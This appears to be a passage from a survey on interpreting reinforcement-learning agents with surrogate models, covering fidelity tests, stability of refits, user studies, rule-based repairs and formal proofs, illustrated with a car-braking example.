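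Cho and colleagues also gave the graphs to a language model and asked it to predict an agent's next activity. On customer-service records from a shop, the model was right 28% of the time with only the run so far, 52% with a description of the whole graph, and 65% with a short list of likely next steps and continuations. They used this dataset to choose the format, but on seven other datasets the short list also beat an earlier method of summarising successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. A language model can therefore predict better from the relevant part of a graph than from the whole graph.

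A single graph built from the runs of four language models contained every transition each model made in a set of customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the graph more than the language model does. The graph is therefore a weak explanation of any one agent. To see how two agents differ, a user has to compare how often each takes the available transitions.

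Other 2026 systems help people understand what an agent has already done. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns a log into a structured report on the user's goal and the agent's actions. *Atlas* (2026), which is unrelated to the Markov chains above, draws a research agent's run as a tree of paths that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. The branches record past decisions and, unlike those in a tree of possible futures, give no probabilities for what the agent will do next.

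## Checking that the simple model matches the policy

Every method described so far returns an explanation, whether or not it is right. CART fits a tree to any set of labelled states, and LIME returns weights even when its linear model fits badly. Before relying on a surrogate, a user therefore has to test it against the original policy. Comparing their actions takes the least work, so that test comes first.

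### Agreement on a stated set of states

Fidelity is the share of test states in which the surrogate g and the original policy π choose the same action:

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the N test states should not include any used for fitting. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) kept only trees that scored at least 99%, so it could treat them as accurate descriptions of the policy.

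A fidelity threshold means little unless the user specifies which states it applies to. The table shows fidelity for a rule that never brakes and for the car's three-test tree, which brakes at 12 m when the speed is above 5 m/s and at 4.5 m otherwise.

| Test states | Three-test tree | Always hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy's run, starting at 10 m/s | 100% | 66% |
| Original policy's run, starting at 7 m/s | 91% | 82% |
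| Even grid, 0–10 m/s and 0–50 m | 94% | 89% |
| Critical states up to 10 m/s | 100% | 0% |

At 7 m/s, the original policy starts braking with 6.6 m left and the tree with 11.5 m left, so they disagree in 7 of the 76 states on the original policy's run. On the tree's run from the same start, they disagree in only 4 of 79, because the tree slows the car to 5 m/s too early but then holds that speed, as the original policy would. The amount of disagreement depends on which policy is driving, so a careful user reports both figures.

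A grid covers situations that no run included, but many of its states may never occur. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) measured agreement on grids for two control tasks. On pole balancing, they found no obvious link between agreement and return for one type of tree, and suspect that the grid contained many states the agents seldom reach.

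The last column of the table shows that a useless surrogate can score well when one action dominates. One remedy is to report agreement separately for each action. On the run from 7 m/s, the tree matches all 14 "brake" decisions and 55 of the 62 "hold" decisions, while the constant rule matches none of the "brake" decisions. Dahlin and colleagues also balanced their training data so that every action was equally common. This stops a fit from ignoring rare actions, but the test states should keep their natural frequencies so that the score shows how often the surrogate errs in use. If the original policy only takes one action, as some of the ReShap agents did, agreement is uninformative and a different test is needed.

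Critical states need a separate agreement score. The rule "brake if d ≤ 9" agreed with the original policy in 93% of states on the usual run, but a car following it still crossed the line. At 10 m/s, the critical states are those where d is between 10 and 11 m, and the rule agrees with the policy in none of them. The original policy's runs contain no critical states, so the user has to create some by starting cars closer to the line. Even if a surrogate makes no mistakes in 100 independently chosen critical states, its true error rate in such states could still be about 3%.

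It also matters how people report errors in such states. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that control a team of drones on a grid. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of test states. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was within two cells. That 7% is a share of the disagreements, equal to about 0.15% of all states, so the error rate when drones are close depends on how often they are close. If they were that close in 20% of states, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 0.7% of those states, compared with about 15% if they were that close in only 1% of states.

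*Understanding Your Agent* (2023) explained single decisions using trees that matched the original policies in 83% to 100% of states. It gave an explanation only when the tree and the policy chose the same action. This simple safeguard avoids explaining an action that the agent did not take, but the explanation can still be wrong, since the tree may choose the same action for different reasons.

### Equal return by different actions

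The next test runs the surrogate in place of the original policy and compares their returns. This can expose a few badly placed errors that an agreement score misses, but equal returns do not show that two policies act alike. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained trees to copy a controller for a cart-pole task. One version agreed with the controller in 95% of states and a simplified version in 84%, yet both earned the maximum return of 500. Al-Tamari and Kadour's smooth network and jerky tree both earned the full 1,000 points. Starting at 7 m/s, the car stops before the line under both the original policy and the three-test tree, although the tree brakes almost 5 m earlier.

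A higher return than the original policy's is also a warning sign that the simple model doesn't match it, as with the lunar landing surrogates in ReShap. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* chose a Ms. Pac-Man tree for a study with people partly because the tree outperformed the original network. That is a good reason to use the tree to play the game, but it doesn't make the tree a more trustworthy explanation of the network.

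Comparing returns from each starting state is more informative than comparing average returns. Suppose the original policy earns 10 from one start and 0 from another, and the surrogate earns 0 and 10. Their averages are equal, even though they succeed from different starts. Dahlin and colleagues therefore ran both policies from each point on a grid of starting states and calculated the root mean squared difference between their returns. Because this measure compares only returns, it cannot detect different actions that lead to the same return. In their Mountain Car experiments, it also predicted a tree's average return less well than agreement did.

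Failures such as collisions are worth counting separately, because a closer copy of a driving policy does not always drive better. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to two hand-written controllers for simulated traffic and measured the average time between collisions or complete standstills. Moderately pruned trees appeared to fail less often than the largest ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees change a vehicle's acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

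A safety result for the surrogate also needs checking on the original policy. Farooq and Iqbal used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a formal model, and found a collision probability of 0.3% for their trees. The networks' probability could be higher by as much as the episode length times the disagreement rate, or 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, but this bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with the 43.8% calculated for the trees. The trees therefore gave a good estimate of the networks' safety and a less accurate one of their success. Because running the networks measures their collision rate directly, the trees are mainly useful for showing which conditions lead to which actions.

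### Refitting the surrogate

Even a surrogate with high fidelity and a good return may give a different explanation when refitted. For example, suppose a user draws 58 states at random from the car's usual run, with repeats allowed, and fits a tree with one test. About 36% of such samples leave out the first braking state, at 10 m/s with 12 m left. Without that state, a distance test and a speed test both separate "hold" from "brake" perfectly, and the software must pick one arbitrarily. If it picks each equally often, about 18% of refits produce the speed-only tree that never stops the car.

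A user should therefore refit the surrogate several times, with new seeds and new runs, and compare the features, thresholds and importances. Comparing only the order of the tests is too strict. For example, the three-test tree could first check whether the distance is at most 4.5 m, then whether it is at most 12 m, and finally whether the speed is above 5 m/s. The reordered tree would look different but choose the same action in every state.

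Ding and colleagues measured stability in two ways. They recorded 10,000 episodes from each of two hand-written controllers, one for cart-pole and one for lunar landing, and trained decision trees to imitate them. Some were soft decision trees, in which each test converts a weighted sum of all features into a probability of taking each branch. Others were cascading decision trees, which the paper proposes. In these, one tree forms a few combined features and a second tree uses them to choose the action.

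They first compared the weights inside the trees. Their distance measure matches each set of weights in one tree with the closest set in the other and averages the differences, so a distance of 0 means the weights are identical. Two trees are "trained alike" if they had the same design, data and settings but came from different training runs.

| Task and type of tree (depth) | Distance to a tree trained alike | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the original controller |
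|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, soft (3) | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| Cart-pole, cascading (1+2) | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| Cart-pole, cascading (2+2) | 0.19 | 1.03 | – |
| Lunar landing, soft (4) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lunar landing, cascading (2+2) | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Lunar landing, cascading (3+3) | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On lunar landing, trees trained alike were more than half as far from each other as from random trees. They were also about as far from the controller they had copied as from random trees. (Ding and colleagues had no cart-pole controller in the form of a tree to compare with.)

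They then compared feature importances for three soft trees of depth 5, which agreed with the lunar landing controller in 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% of test states. They calculated the importance of all eight features at each step of one recorded episode in three ways: by adding up the weights along the tree's path, by giving more weight to confident tests, and by using the output's rate of change. The three trees gave considerably different importances under every method. Every tree received the same states, so different routes through the task can't explain this. Different actions explain at most a small part of it, since any two of the trees could disagree in at most about 6% of the test states.

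Ding and colleagues conclude that trees trained to imitate an agent are not suitable for interpreting it. One reason they give is that soft trees lose accuracy when simplified to one feature per test for readability. On cart-pole, this simplification reduced a soft tree's agreement with the agent from 94.5% to 50.0% and its return from 500 to about 43.

The lunar landing results justify a strong warning, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The smallest cascading trees for cart-pole were almost identical across runs. The loss of accuracy occurs when soft trees are converted to test one feature at a time, so it doesn't apply to CART, which builds its trees that way from the start. Trees with different weights may also make nearly the same decisions, especially when features rise and fall together.

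Neural networks can vary in the same way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks on the same data to drive a simulated taxi. Using a model checker, they confirmed that 82 behaved identically in every state they could reach while completing five jobs. For each network, they then ranked the ten input features by how strongly each affected the output. Only 21 of the 82 networks had the same full ranking as another. In those 21, the same four features always ranked highest, although their order varied.

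Surrogates that behave identically can therefore differ on which features matter. If refits of a surrogate disagree, the user should report only the parts that recur, such as a feature that appears in every tree. Even those parts may misrepresent how the original network works, because all the refits learned from the same kind of data.

### When the surrogate becomes the policy

The stability objection no longer applies if the surrogate itself controls the agent. The tree's tests then determine the actions, so the path through the tree is the actual rule behind a decision. It does not matter that another training run would have produced a different tree, just as a company can explain its written rules even though a different committee might have written others. Ding and colleagues accept this argument and also train trees directly by reinforcement learning. One of their cart-pole trees came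 close to a known rule that pushes the cart according to a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular speed.

A deployed tree needs a high return, so *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits trees to maximise total reward instead of the number of matching actions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that training a tree directly is harder to keep stable than training a neural network, partly because the agent's data change as it learns. Its method collects more experience between updates as training proceeds and averages each update over a large batch. An operator can also train several trees and deploy the best one. Someone who has to explain a network already in use cannot do this, and the objection still applies.

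### Size and reading time

A surrogate can pass all these tests and still be too big to read. Its size is easy to measure by its leaves, parameters or depth. In the drone study, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised the number of leaves per tree from about 1,800 to 4,200 but raised agreement only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Both trees are too big to read in full, so Farooq and Iqbal propose auditing small parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to actions near a possible collision. Bewley and colleagues also counted how many different features a tree uses, because a reader has to understand each one.

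Reading time is a more direct measure. Qian and colleagues recorded how long people took to answer questions about a tree, but such studies are too expensive to repeat for thousands of surrogates. Kohler and colleagues therefore looked for measures that need no participants. In their 2025 benchmark, they applied the two measures from the first section, running time and size in memory, to about 40,000 small policies that imitate trained networks, including linear models, trees and small neural networks. Writing each policy as a plain program makes the comparison fairer, because fast library code for multiplying matrices could otherwise make a neural network look simpler than it is.

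Policies that were more readable by these measures did not necessarily get less reward, and some got more. The measures also led to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, which is some evidence that running time and memory are reasonable proxies for readability when comparing broad types of model.

These measures are less useful for judging a particular surrogate. A processor evaluates "v²/10 + 2 ≥ d" about as easily as three comparisons, but a person would probably prefer the comparisons to squaring 8.5 in their head. Renaming "distance to the line" to "x₅" makes the program much harder to understand but changes neither measure. The benchmark also scored policies by reward, so it shows which readable policies can replace a network, but not which ones explain it faithfully.

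### How far the match extends

A local surrogate should come with a stated range over which it holds. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes how to estimate this range using only a model's outputs. The method looks for the largest box around the explained point in which a measure of quality, such as fidelity, stays above a threshold. It samples points in a box, enlarges the box if all of them pass, and tries a smaller one if any fails. It only has to test the part of each new box outside the last one that passed.

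The linear surrogate 2v − 8 − d approximates the car's braking score near 10 m/s and 12 m. Its error is 0.1δ² when the speed differs from 10 m/s by δ. If the user accepts an error of up to 0.1, boxes that extend 0.5 and 1 in each direction pass, but boxes that extend 2 and 1.5 fail. Further steps bring the limit back towards 1, so the surrogate is accurate enough from 9 to 11 m/s.

Random samples can miss a small bad region. If the surrogate fails in 0.1% of the box, 1,000 uniformly random samples miss every failure about 37% of the time. One version of the method therefore samples more densely around the worst points it has found. Dhurandhar and colleagues designed it for single predictions, so a user who applies it to a policy should also check how many steps pass before the surrogate's action first differs from the policy's. On the run from 7 m/s, the three-test tree first differs from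 the policy on the 56th action.

The range also covers conditions outside the features' usual values. Bewley and colleagues tested trees on five road layouts. Trees trained only on the largest layout worked well on the others, while trees trained only on the smallest did not, probably because it produced too few different arrangements of vehicles. Gross and colleagues took five of their taxi networks that behaved identically over five jobs and tested whether they could complete seven. The probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. These differences could not have been predicted from perfect fidelity on the original task, so anyone claiming fidelity should specify the task and the starting conditions as well as the states.

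### Common failures and a worked report card

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, but the surrogate fails when it acts | Errors in critical states; no data from the surrogate's own runs | Score critical states separately; add states the surrogate reaches; weight errors by cost |
| A constant action scores almost as well | One action dominates the test states | Report agreement for each action |
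| Equal return, but low agreement | Several behaviours earn the same reward | Refit for agreement, or use the surrogate only as a controller |
| Agreement stops rising as the tree grows | Missing features; unsuitable tests | Add features; allow slanted tests; explain a smaller region |
| Refits give different reasons | Features that change together; too little variety in the data | Vary the starting states; report only what recurs |
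| Good results on old runs, poor results on new ones | Conditions outside the surrogate's range | Test new starts and settings; state the range |

The report card below applies the tests to the rule "brake when d ≤ 2v − 8", which comes from the linear surrogate near v = 10 m/s and d = 12 m.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement near the explained state (even grid, 9–11 m/s and 9–15 m) | 99.4%; always holding scores 49% |
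| Agreement on the original policy's usual run | 39 of 58 states (67%); always holding scores 38 |
| Agreement on the rule's own run | 50 of 57 states (88%) |
| Agreement in critical states | 100% from 9 to 11 m/s |
| Return from the usual start | −100; the car crosses the line at 4 m/s |
| Stability | Refitting at 9.5 m/s gives d ≤ 1.9v − 7.025, which moves the braking point by at most 0.13 m between 9 and 11 m/s |
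| Size | One test with two numbers |
| Range | Braking point within 0.1 m of the policy's from 9 to 11 m/s |

The low score on the usual run has two causes. All 20 braking states lie exactly on the policy's braking boundary, so even the 2.5 cm error at 9.5 m/s counts as a full disagreement. As the car slows further, it leaves the rule's range and the errors grow to several metres. An inspector can safely use this rule to explain why a car at 10 m/s starts braking at 12 m, but should not use it to predict the rest of the stop or to drive the car.

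## Whether simple models help people predict and correct an agent

A surrogate can match a policy closely and still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers have therefore shown people simple models and asked them to predict the agent's next action. They have also used simple models to look for an agent's mistakes, then tested whether the agent does better after a repair.

### Full trees and trees that refer to a known rule

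People often explain by contrast. For example, a manager might say that a new driver drives like the old one but brakes earlier in the rain. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* tested whether this kind of explanation makes a decision tree easier to use.

Participants saw a 20 × 20 maze with an agent's position marked and used a tree to predict its next move. A complete tree gave an action in every leaf. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from "Alice", an imaginary player whose rule participants had memorised. Alice goes up when her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something blocks her. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. Each person answered eight questions, one for each type of tree in each row below.

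| Complete tree / contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small / small | 86% | 80% | no clear difference | complete |
| small / large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| large / small | 84% | 92% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| large / large | 90% | 80% | complete | no clear difference |

Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even at half the size. The differences in accuracy were not significant either, but with about 50 answers per cell, only a large difference would have been.

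The three-test tree for the car suggests one reason. Suppose the reader already knows the rule "brake at 12 m or less". The tree differs from this rule only when the speed is at most 5 m/s and the distance is between 4.5 and 12 m. Describing that exception takes three tests, as many as the whole tree, and the reader must also remember the old rule. A contrast with a known rule saves effort only if the exception is much simpler than the policy.

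The study recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice, leaving 51. Some may have rushed, but a failure rate of 41% suggests that many people need training before they can use even a small tree. The policies were randomly generated rules, which the trees matched almost perfectly, so the results measure how well people read trees. Someone using a tree to predict a trained network would also have to deal with the tree's errors.

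### Naming the action that comes next

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first asked 30 people to explain what agents were doing in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their 240 explanations often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. For example, the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The researchers call the later action "distal" and built a method that includes it in explanations.

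The method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, with no more leaves than the agent has actions. A causal graph shows which quantities each action affects and how these lead to reward. The method drops any test on the tree's path that lies outside the action's causal chain. A small neural network then uses the agent's recent states and actions to predict the distal action, a later action that the current one enables. One explanation is that the agent trains marines because it has fewer units than the optimal 18, and that training them will enable it to attack and destroy enemy units and buildings. To answer "why not?" questions, the method moves a feature just past a threshold in the tree and contrasts the new value with the actual one.

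Ninety people then tried these explanations on three tasks built with StarCraft II. The agent fights an enemy in the first task, rescues a missing unit in the second, and builds structures with the participant in the third. Each person saw all three tasks and all three conditions in varying combinations, and answered four questions per task. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
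|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both figures for causal explanations in the first task.) Distal explanations beat no explanation in every task, which is good evidence that explanations containing a surrogate can help people. They beat causal explanations significantly only in the building task, where participants chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. The clearest advantage was therefore in working with the agent.

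The study also can't separate the effects of the tree and the distal action, because the causal explanations it used for comparison had neither. The large gain in the building task suggests that the distal action was responsible, because a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing for.

Satisfaction followed a similar pattern. In the building task, distal explanations got the top mark for completeness in 40% of ratings, compared with 20% for causal ones. In the rescue task, the figures were 33% and 35%.

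### Following a tree without understanding the agent

In their study of ReShap, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. The tree's features were numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, so a question listed values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". The tree printed in the paper starts with feature 13, but the questions give only features 2, 4 and 12, so participants seem to have used a different tree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the original network would have chosen another.

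This test measures whether people can follow the tree, and a person can get full marks without knowing basic facts about the game, such as that it has ghosts. People must be able to follow the tree to use it, but they learn little about the agent by following it. Suppose people follow a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the network in 80% of states. If the two kinds of error are independent, people who rely on the tree will correctly predict the network's action only about 72% of the time, not counting cases where they misread the tree and happen to choose the right action.

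A test of understanding would take the tree away, show people a new game screen and ask them to predict what the network will do. It would also need a comparison group that had only watched the agent play, like the one in the StarCraft study. In that study's rescue task, people without any explanation were right 62% of the time, so a score of 62% with a tree would have meant that the tree added nothing.

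Qian and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the model's reliability, and one rating of one tree can't show this. An experimenter could test for it by giving half the participants a tree that matches the network in 95% of states and the other half a tree that matches it in 60%. If both groups reported the same trust, their ratings would reflect how the tree looks or how easy it is to follow.

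The surrogate "brake if d ≤ 20" has a single test and stops the car safely, so a user might well trust it completely, even though the original policy starts to brake at a different point.

Ratings from experts are informed opinions about readability, but they also don't show that the experts can predict an agent's actions or spot its faults. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by four methods. The paper's own method, INTERPRETER, scored highest for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them and whether it acts for the right reasons.

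*ORCAID* used six language models instead of human raters, and they rated its rules above ordinary trees in most tasks. This is a cheap way to compare formats, but the paper doesn't show whether people would agree.

### Displays for developers and seafarers

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it and how much time they have. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, designed two displays for the ship-docking network described earlier. Both use feature attributions from a tree that has linear models in its leaves and runs alongside the network.

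A developer works in a simulator, has plenty of time and wants to find unusual failures, so the developer's display plots every feature, action and attribution at each step of an episode. It also shades the gap between the network's action and the tree's to show where the explanation is less trustworthy.

A seafarer on a real ship has to decide quickly whether to take over, while also watching other instruments. The second display draws the thrusters' forces on a picture of the ship and combines the attributions into four bars: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Gjærum and colleagues calculate each bar by adding up the absolute attributions of the features in its group across all five control outputs. They warn that a long velocity bar means velocity mattered to the network's action, not that the ship is moving fast.

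The bars are quick to read, but adding features together loses information. A seafarer can't tell from the obstacle bar whether the obstacle made the network steer left or right. Velocity also combines three features while heading has only one, so if all eight features contributed equally, velocity would get 37.5% of the total and heading 12.5%. The right test of such a display is whether seafarers using it intervene when, and only when, they should.

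Gjærum and colleagues also changed how they build the tree, so that it is split first on the ship's position and heading, then on obstacles, then on speeds. This puts related tests close together, so a developer can find the part of the tree that applies to a situation. The two best trees had 100 and 312 leaves, compared with 467 for one built without the fixed order, but all three are too big to read in full.

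### Finding faults by enforcing the agent's own rules

A simple model can also help people correct an agent. LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, looks for things an agent has learned in one situation but not in similar ones. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent for 600 episodes, explain a sample of its decisions with LIME, and add up each feature's importance for taking or avoiding each action.
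2. Mine short rules from the recorded decisions, favouring conditions that separate the actions well and use important features. Some rules name an action to take and others an action to avoid. Keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of states.
3. Extend each rule to related situations that people specify, such as the same maze position turned by 90 degrees.
4. Run the agent again while enforcing the extended rules. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had a weakness.

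In one Pac-Man maze, the agent had learned not to go north when there was a wall to the north and no food that way. For some of the other directions, it had learned the same rule only with extra conditions. Enforcing the rule without those conditions for the other three directions raised the reward.

The researchers tested LEGIBLE on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five trained networks for each. In the next table, the random rules are similar to the mined rules in length and feature values but ignore the task's symmetries. The last column shows results for networks trained for twice as long, without rules.

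| Task | Rule sets that raised reward | Random rule sets that did | Reward, network alone | Reward with rules | Reward after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
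| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 42 | 110 | 69 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 | 499 |

The Pac-Man results are convincing because rules raised the reward by 20% to 52%, while random rules seldom helped and longer training made little difference. The rules apparently corrected flaws in the agents' policies that more training of the same kind would not have fixed.

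The driving results are harder to interpret. In three of the five tasks, random rules exposed weaknesses more often than LEGIBLE's rules did. Reward on the fast highway quadrupled, but longer training also raised it by more than half, so the original networks were probably far from fully trained. The significance test can also pass up to 5% of rule sets that have no effect, the same share that LEGIBLE found on the ordinary highway. LEGIBLE's rules still have one advantage over random ones, because all the rules in a set come from one original rule, so a rise in reward points to what the agent failed to generalise.

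For the car, a sensible relation is that if the policy brakes at some speed and distance, it should also brake at that speed when the line is closer. Suppose a faulty network follows the braking formula, except that at 10 m/s with 10 to 10.5 m left it holds its speed. A mined rule prescribes braking at 10 m/s with 11 to 12 m left, and the relation extends it to shorter distances. From a late start at 10 m/s with 10.4 m left, the faulty network crosses the line, but with the extended rule the car stops in time. From the usual start at 50 m, the rule changes nothing because the car slows down before it gets that close. The evaluation therefore has to include situations where the fault matters.

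*ORCAID* applies the same idea to continuous actions. It mirrors its rules along chosen features, such as left and right, and lets them override the network in the mirrored regions. The gains were much smaller, at best 5.0% on the double pendulum and 4.2% on the swimming robot, and no mirrored rule helped on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. A mirrored rule can improve a network only if the network performs worse on one side than on the other.

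### Editing a policy written as a program

INTERPRETER fits a tree to a trained agent, much as DAgger or VIPER does, and turns the tree into a short Python program. Each test in the program uses one feature or the difference between two, such as the vertical gap between the ball and the player's paddle. A person can then correct the policy by changing a line of code.

In Seaquest, players are supposed to rescue divers, according to the player's manual, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for rescuing the divers the submarine has picked up. Neither the network nor the program learned to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the program that sends the submarine up when a diver feature is above zero. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Longer training would probably not have fixed the original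 behavior, because the agent earned no reward for rescuing divers.

Kohler and colleagues cite work by Delfosse and others on concept bottlenecks, which make a policy act on named objects instead of pixels. By their account, Delfosse and others found that Pong agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The heights of the paddle and the ball are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake goes unnoticed, but many agents fail when the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

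One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's Pong program also used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game, and its performance no longer dropped against the motionless opponent.

The program alone could not have shown that the original network relies on the opponent. With such a high correlation, the fitting algorithm could use either height with almost the same accuracy. Running the network itself against a motionless opponent shows whether it does. The edit also leaves the network unchanged, so anyone who wants to keep using the network has to correct it separately. The earlier work did this by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

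In another experiment, Kohler and colleagues fitted a program to a known rule, a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize that applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose the same action as the expert every time. Yet some of its tests subtract the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, which makes no physical sense. An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible features, but a reader who took its tests literally would not learn the expert's rule. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may therefore not show how the original policy chooses its actions.

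Editing can also make up for a program that is too small. No single program of up to 64 nodes could match the network at Tennis, where the player changes ends of the court. Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node program for each end and added a test that picks between them. The pair beat a single 64-node program.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Test runs cover only some starting states, but for a small tree, a computer can sometimes check all of them. Bastani and colleagues did this for a 31-node tree that VIPER produced for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Like the original network, the tree played perfectly in tests.

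The proof works because, within each region of the state space, the tree chooses one action and the next state is a linear function of the current one. The proof only has to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after every return. Bastani and colleagues wrote this claim as a combination of linear inequalities and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to look for a starting state that violates it.

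The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix this. One is to add a test at the top of the decision tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree failed. The other is to make the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

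The three-test tree for the car is small enough to check by hand for every start at up to 10 m/s with more than 12 m left. The car moves at most 1 m per step, so at 10 m/s it starts braking with more than 11 m left and needs only 10 m to stop. Slower cars have more room. If the tree stops braking at 5 m/s or less because more than 4.5 m remain, it brakes again with more than 4 m left, and the car then needs at most 2.5 m to stop. From any of these starts, the car therefore stops at least 1 m before the line. This argument covers infinitely many starts, which no finite set of test runs could do.

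Checking a network is much slower than checking a decision tree. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far all the features could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network with the same seven inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

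Some of Bastani and colleagues' other proofs are narrower. For a cart-pole task, they used a solver to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. In another version of the task, the tree earned the full reward, but neither the tree nor the original network was stable, meaning that neither would reliably settle at its target. They solved this by having the tree imitate a different controller, designed for stability, instead of the network.

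### When a proof or repair applies to the original policy

A proof or repair made on a surrogate holds for the original policy only if the surrogate replaces that policy or someone confirms the fault in the original. In the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues checked their counterexample, a missed ball, on the original network and found that the network did not have this fault, though they could not rule out others. An inspector would therefore have been wrong to report the missed ball as a defect of the network, and would have had no grounds to approve the network based on the repaired tree's proof.

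A proof about the surrogate also covers the original only if the task is small enough to confirm that the two agree in every state the agent can reach. Even a very high fidelity score is not enough. The faulty car network and the correct one take the same actions on the usual run, so a surrogate fitted to that run could pass every proof while the faulty network still drives across the line from a late start.

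Checking a suspected fault usually takes little effort. The inspector runs the original policy from the state where the surrogate failed. If the original fails too, one run is enough to establish the fault. If it succeeds, the surrogate was wrong about that state, but the original may still fail elsewhere.

LEGIBLE enforces its rules on the original network and measures the change in reward. The repaired agent is the network combined with the rules, so the rules do not have to describe the network perfectly. An edited INTERPRETER program corrects the agent only if the program replaces the original policy. Before making that replacement, the operator should repeat the usual tests of return and safety, because an edit that improves behavior in one situation may cause harm in another.
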